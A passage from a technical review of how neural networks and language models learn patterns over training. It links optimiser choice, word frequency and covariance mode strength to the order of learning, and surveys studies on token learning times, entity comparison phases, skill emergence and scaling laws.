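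With a fixed amount of data, larger batches mean fewer steps. In sign descent, a larger batch also makes the sign of each gradient more reliable, and while noise dominates, quadrupling the batch size doubles the average movement per step. SGD's average movement per step does not increase with batch size. Experiments by Yadav and colleagues fit this account. In their model, which has one score for each of 10,000 words, sign descent ended with a higher loss than SGD at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024 words, but a lower loss at 32,768.

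Srećković and colleagues also repeated the analysis by word frequency. With large batches, SGD fell behind Adam on all tokens, and most of all on rare ones, as Kunstner and colleagues had found. With small batches, the gap was no longer larger on rare tokens, even though they made up the same share of the data. Imbalance therefore slows SGD most when it has few steps to learn.

### How much the optimiser explains

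In all these runs, both optimisers made faster progress on frequent tokens than on rare ones. Adam narrows this gap, but it does not make language models learn all words at the same time. Exact sign descent would nearly do so in the one-layer model.

Several failures of the linear prediction occur without Adam. Linear attention learned equally strong components at different times under plain gradient descent. A ReLU network is conjectured to need d² steps of SGD to learn a product of three bits. In the task with one relevant token, gradient flow produces a plateau that grows with sequence length. These failures come from how the network multiplies its weights together, and from how little of the covariance in the data reaches a weight while other parts of the network are untrained.

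A different optimiser can shorten such a plateau by enlarging tiny gradients, but it cannot add a direction that the gradient lacks. Adam and Muon have nothing to rescale when a transformer predicts as well as it can from the last symbol and the gradient is exactly zero. Zucchet and colleagues trained a standard transformer with Adam, and its plateau still grew with sequence length.

When patterns require the same computation, the optimiser can better explain why differences in their strength or frequency have less effect than the linear theory predicts. The comparison by Srećković and colleagues is the most direct test of this in language models, but it sorts tokens only by frequency, so it doesn't show whether SGD and Adam would learn simple and complex patterns of equal frequency in the same order.

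## Language models in pretraining

In pretraining, the main stage of its training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining meets almost none of the linear theory's conditions. But one simplified version of next-token prediction is exactly a two-layer linear network, so the theory gives a prediction to compare with real models.

### A table of possible next words

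Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from a table with a column for each distinct context in the training text and a row for each word in the vocabulary. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries.

The animals and plants become a small example of next-word prediction if each property is the start of a sentence, such as "the organism that flies is", and the four organisms are the possible next words. The table of ones and zeros stays the same, but the properties are now the inputs and the organisms the outputs. Subtracting the averages turns the column for "grows" into zeros, because any of the four words can follow that sentence start, and removes the mode that all four organisms share. The other modes keep their strengths, which are √3 for the animal–plant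 mode and 1 for each of the remaining two.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis call the modes of the table "concepts". To find when a model learns each one, they assume that training can adjust the vector for every context freely. A transformer, however, has to compute that vector from the words in the context. The score of a word after a context is the inner product of their vectors, so the scores form a matrix product WH. With squared loss, training minimises the distance between WH and the table. Each context then acts as a one-hot input, and H and W are the two layers of a linear network with white inputs. In the limit of tiny initial weights, the network learns mode k at a time proportional to 1/σₖ, where σₖ is the mode's strength in the table.

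This prediction depends only indirectly on frequency. By the same rule as for items and properties, a block of n contexts that share k possible next words has a strength of about √(nk) in a large vocabulary. Because n and k count distinct contexts and words, the strength does not depend on how often each context occurs or how likely each possible next word is. Frequent words still have an advantage, but only because they tend to follow more distinct contexts.

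The reason for ignoring the probabilities applies to the end of training and may not apply to the beginning. Under cross-entropy, the scores can keep growing without limit, and earlier work by Zhao and others showed that the part that keeps growing depends only on which words can follow which contexts.

### Broad classes first in a small transformer

Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with subjects such as dog, trout and tulip. In the table for these sentences, the strongest mode separates animals from plants. The researchers grouped the contexts by the set of words that can follow them and checked which group the model's predictions matched. The model learned broad classes, such as animals and plants, by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data) and finer ones, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce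 with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200.

The order of learning agrees with the theory, but there are too few snapshots to test the 1/σₖ law. They also don't rule out word frequency as the explanation for the order. If every permitted sentence occurs equally often, an attribute shared by eight animals appears in four times as many sentences as one shared by two.

Another experiment deliberately varied class frequency by training a three-layer convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. The theory gives three modes, which separate the two common classes from each other, the common classes from the rare ones, and the two rare classes from each other. Their strengths are in the ratio 3.2 to 2.3 to 1, respectively. By step 13 the network could tell the common classes apart but still misclassified the rare ones. At step 55 it confused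 only the two rare classes, and by step 60 it made no errors. In the squared-loss model, giving the rare classes more weight made all three strengths equal, and the modes then grew at the same time. Frequency therefore sets the order in this case through its effect on mode strength.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis name several gaps between their theory and real language models. The theory assumes that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary, while most large models have far fewer. It is also unclear how a transformer's structure fits into the theory. The timing law holds only for squared loss. Under cross-entropy the modes affect one another, and no one has solved the dynamics even for this simple model. In a simulation with cross-entropy, the stronger modes still started growing first, but no mode levelled off.

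### Word frequencies, then longer sequences

The choice of loss also affects the role of frequency. Suppose the same model starts near zero and trains with cross-entropy. It then gives each of the V words a probability of 1/V. Let πⱼ be the share of the text in which context j occurs, q the overall frequency of word z, and P the share of the text in which z follows j. The initial push on the score of z after j is

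P − πⱼ/V = (P − πⱼq) + πⱼ(q − 1/V).

The first term on the right is the covariance between the context and the next word. The second is a single mode that raises the scores of frequent words in every context. Both terms contain actual frequencies, which the table of possible next words omits.

The second term can easily be stronger at first. For example, with one-word contexts and a vocabulary of 10,000 words that follows Zipf's law, the word-frequency mode has a strength of about 0.017. If the most common word follows the third most common one 30 percent of the time, instead of the 10 percent its frequency predicts, that pair contributes a covariance of only about 0.007, though several such pairs can add up within one mode. The model would therefore probably learn overall word frequencies before it learned which words follow which.

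Michaelov and colleagues found that real language models also learn the frequencies of single words before those of longer sequences. They cite similar results from Belrose and colleagues (2024), who measured how far the predictions of Pythia, a family of open language models, were from those of unigram and bigram models at different points in training.

To find out whether the stages depend on the transformer architecture, Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 models with about 130 to 170 million weights each. Six were transformers, six used the Mamba architecture and six used RWKV, a modern recurrent network. Models with the same random seed were trained on the same text in the same order. From step 80 on, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures. All three kinds of model went through the same stages.

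This makes it less likely that attention causes the stages. Small transformers can get stuck at shorter contexts because they have not yet formed the attention heads that reach further back, but RWKV and Mamba pass information along differently. Those architectures could have a similar obstacle, but the simpler explanation is that the order comes from the text and the task.

It is less clear which property of the text produces these stages. They fit both the frequency and simplicity explanations, and they also fit covariance strength, because a longer sequence usually has a smaller covariance with the next word. Michaelov and colleagues found that even late in training, the models gave common words higher probabilities than the preceding four words justified, so frequency still influenced their predictions.

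Co-occurrence counts may also explain early learning better than later learning. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) examines how much a token for an object in a scene helps a model predict the object's name in speech. In transformers and Mamba-2, the gains from the scene token at first followed how often the two tokens had occurred near each other, but later gains departed from these counts. In an LSTM, an older recurrent network, the gains followed the counts more and more closely but stayed small.

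### When a model learns individual tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens as a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token in its context and defined the token's learning time as the midpoint of the drop. The loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds.

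On average, the model learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones. It also learned tokens later if they needed a longer context. Wang and colleagues defined the context a token needs as the shortest one that gave 90 percent of the performance with the full context. The trend continued for contexts longer than 256 tokens. The model learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages early, and tokens from code last.

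Wang and colleagues report the trends for token rarity and context length separately, so rare tokens could be learned late partly because they tend to need more context. Learning in order of mode strength would also produce both trends, since covariance usually falls when a token is rarer and when the relevant words are further away. Separating these explanations would require comparing rare and common tokens that need equally long contexts.

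The researchers also trained a small transformer on artificial data to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with ten expression lengths that were equally common. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last, which the frequency of each length cannot explain. Covariance with single inputs cannot explain this order in general either, because in a sum of random numbers modulo 23, no single number has any covariance with the answer, whether the sum has two terms or ten.

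That leaves two explanations for why the model learned long expressions later. Long expressions require it to combine more inputs, and they use the same operations as short ones, so it may need to learn the short ones first. The model trained on all lengths together, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have learned the long expressions even later without the short ones.

One result on real text does not fit the linear theory. In a linear network, a mode that takes ten times as long to learn also takes ten times as long to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final value. But when Wang and colleagues aligned the drops in loss by learning time, the drops had much the same shape for early and late tokens. Weaker covariance strength alone would have made the late drops slower. The comparison does not test the theory directly, because a token's loss can depend on many modes.

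### Which country is larger?

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data to find out what causes the order. They studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France occurs about three times as often as Brazil in the text they used, so a model that picks the more frequent name answers France. A model can also answer by position, always picking the country named first or always the one named last.

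They trained models with 163 million weights on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text, to which they added different shares of sentences with correct comparisons. At each checkpoint, they used a regression to test whether frequency, position or true size best predicted the model's choices.

| Share of comparison sentences | What the model's answers followed |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01% | frequency, then position until the end |
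| 0.1% | frequency, then position for a short time, then true size from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | frequency, then true size within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase peaked at step 200 in every case. To test its cause, Chan and colleagues selected text in which all countries occurred about equally often. This made the phase much weaker, and it almost disappeared when they also balanced the comparison sentences. The models also learned the true sizes sooner. This is direct evidence that raw frequency produces the first phase, although evening out the counts meant choosing different passages, which also changed the topics of the text.

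The result is consistent with learning in order of mode strength, because the word-frequency mode should be among the first a model learns. But the experiment did not vary mode strength while holding word frequency fixed, so it gives no evidence that covariance matters separately from frequency.

The position phase is harder to explain. The test used every pair in both orders, so position did not predict the right answer. Ordinary text may well teach a model to favour certain positions, since a name that has just occurred often occurs again, but Chan and colleagues did not measure this. They leave the question of what causes the bias to future work.

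The last phase depended on how many comparison sentences the model saw. Chan and colleagues conclude that the model never learns the task below a critical density of these sentences. The linear theory suggests that learning might only be delayed. A model can solve the comparisons by giving each country a score that rises with its area and choosing the country with the higher score, so each name has some covariance with the answer. The strength of this pattern is proportional to the share of comparison sentences, so a linear network would learn it later with a lower share, but would still learn it. Training runs of fixed length cannot distinguish a true threshold from a very long delay.

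The same phases appeared in OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data. At the earliest checkpoint of the model with 32 billion weights, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of 18 variants of the task. These included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller value, where picking the more familiar name is usually wrong. The model therefore wasn't using frequency just because it gave good answers.

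On the question about area, this model began to follow the true values after about 400 billion tokens, and a model with 13 billion weights did so after about a trillion. Models with 1 and 7 billion weights kept following position until the end of training. All four models trained on natural text, so the density of comparison sentences alone does not explain why only the larger ones learned the task. These results are observational, so they cannot show what caused the phases at that scale.

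### Skills and their parts

Models also acquire whole skills in a fairly stable order. Liu and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, with a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Models first learned copying and simple questions about who a pronoun refers to. They then learned to change letters to upper or lower case, followed by grammatical changes such as turning "run" into "running", and then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and reasoning came late.

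Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires changing both the verb form and the capitalization. In 54 of 76 cases, models passed the accuracy threshold on the combined task no earlier than on its parts. In 19 cases they passed it before one of the parts, and in 3 cases before both. Models therefore usually learn composite skills after their parts or at the same time, but they don't always have to pass the test on each part first.

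Models may pass tests of component skills before tests of their combination because the combination depends on those skills, but the accuracy threshold also favours this order. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right 88 percent of the time and makes its errors independently. It gets both right 77 percent of the time, so with a threshold of 80 percent it passes on each part but not on the combination, even if learning one part never helped it learn another. Combined tasks are probably also rarer in ordinary text, which could delay learning them. A test of dependence would have to withhold one part from the training data and measure the effect on the combination.

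The agreement between models is some evidence that raw frequency alone does not explain the order in which skills emerge. Amber and Crystal trained on very different mixtures of text and code, yet their orders had a correlation of 0.87. But all the models learned from large collections of text that probably share many frequencies. Liu and colleagues compared the tasks by when they emerged and how the models represented them, and neither comparison shows how strong or common each skill's pattern is in the data.

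### Mode strengths in real text

A direct test of the theory would be to calculate the modes of a real corpus, rank them by strength, and check when a large transformer learns each one. Separate studies provide the parts needed for this test.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, calculated modes for text from the Pile, a large public data set. In the matrix relating each token to the next, the strongest mode links words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" to a comma. Its strength is 33.9, about what 1,150 different tokens would produce if a comma always followed them. In the matrix relating pairs of tokens to the next token, one of the strongest modes links "in response" and "in order" to "to", and another predicts closing brackets.

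Each distinct context counts once in these matrices, however often it occurs, as in the table by Zhao and Thrampoulidis. The strengths therefore don't reflect how often each context occurs, which affects ordinary training. Chen and Murfet used the modes to study the shape of the loss around a model's weights, not when the model learns each mode. Following Rogers and McClelland, they consider it reasonable that a model has little gradient for fine distinctions until it has learned the broad ones.

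*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines a measure of how strongly a trained model responds to each mode. Applying it at many checkpoints could show when a model learns each mode. Wang and colleagues report learning times for individual tokens, but each token may involve many modes, so these times cannot be matched directly to a list of strengths. Karkada and colleagues found that large transformers contain the geometry predicted by word co-occurrence, which is evidence that these statistics matter but does not show the order in which models learn them.

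In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) compare mode strengths with learning, measured by the amount of data a model needs. For each distance n, they calculated the covariance matrix between tokens n places apart and took the strength of its strongest mode. This strength fell as n^(−0.88) in TinyStories, a collection of short artificial stories. In a collection of Wikipedia articles, it fell as n^(−0.94) for distances up to a few dozen tokens.

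With P tokens of training data, chance fluctuations in such a matrix are about 1/√P in size. A model can detect a mode of strength s only if s is larger than these fluctuations, so it needs data proportional to 1/s². In TinyStories, doubling the distance should therefore multiply the data needed by about 3.4. Under the linear theory's 1/s law, the learning time would be multiplied by only about 1.8, because the theory assumes that the network already has the exact covariance and only has to grow the mode.

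The researchers trained separate transformers on different amounts of text and measured their loss with 1, 2, 3 and more preceding tokens available. The loss curves differed widely, but nearly coincided when they rescaled the amount of data by the amount predicted to be necessary for each number of preceding tokens, and the loss by a power of that number. For TinyStories, the match visibly worsened for most models when they changed the exponent of 0.88 by more than its margin of error. The theory also predicted how fast the overall loss falls with more data, with no parameters fitted to the loss curves.

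This is good evidence that covariance strength limits how far back a model can use context. In the largest runs, the limit was a few tens of tokens. The comparison does not show the order of learning within a single run, because a separate model was trained for each amount of data. But when a model trains on each text only once, the amount of data it has seen grows during training, so it may not learn weak modes until it has seen enough data, even if those modes could otherwise grow faster.

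The study also doesn't fully separate covariance strength from distance. The exponents for the two collections are so similar that their margins of error overlap, and a rule based only on distance could fit both. Text in which the covariance falls much faster or more slowly with distance would be a better test.
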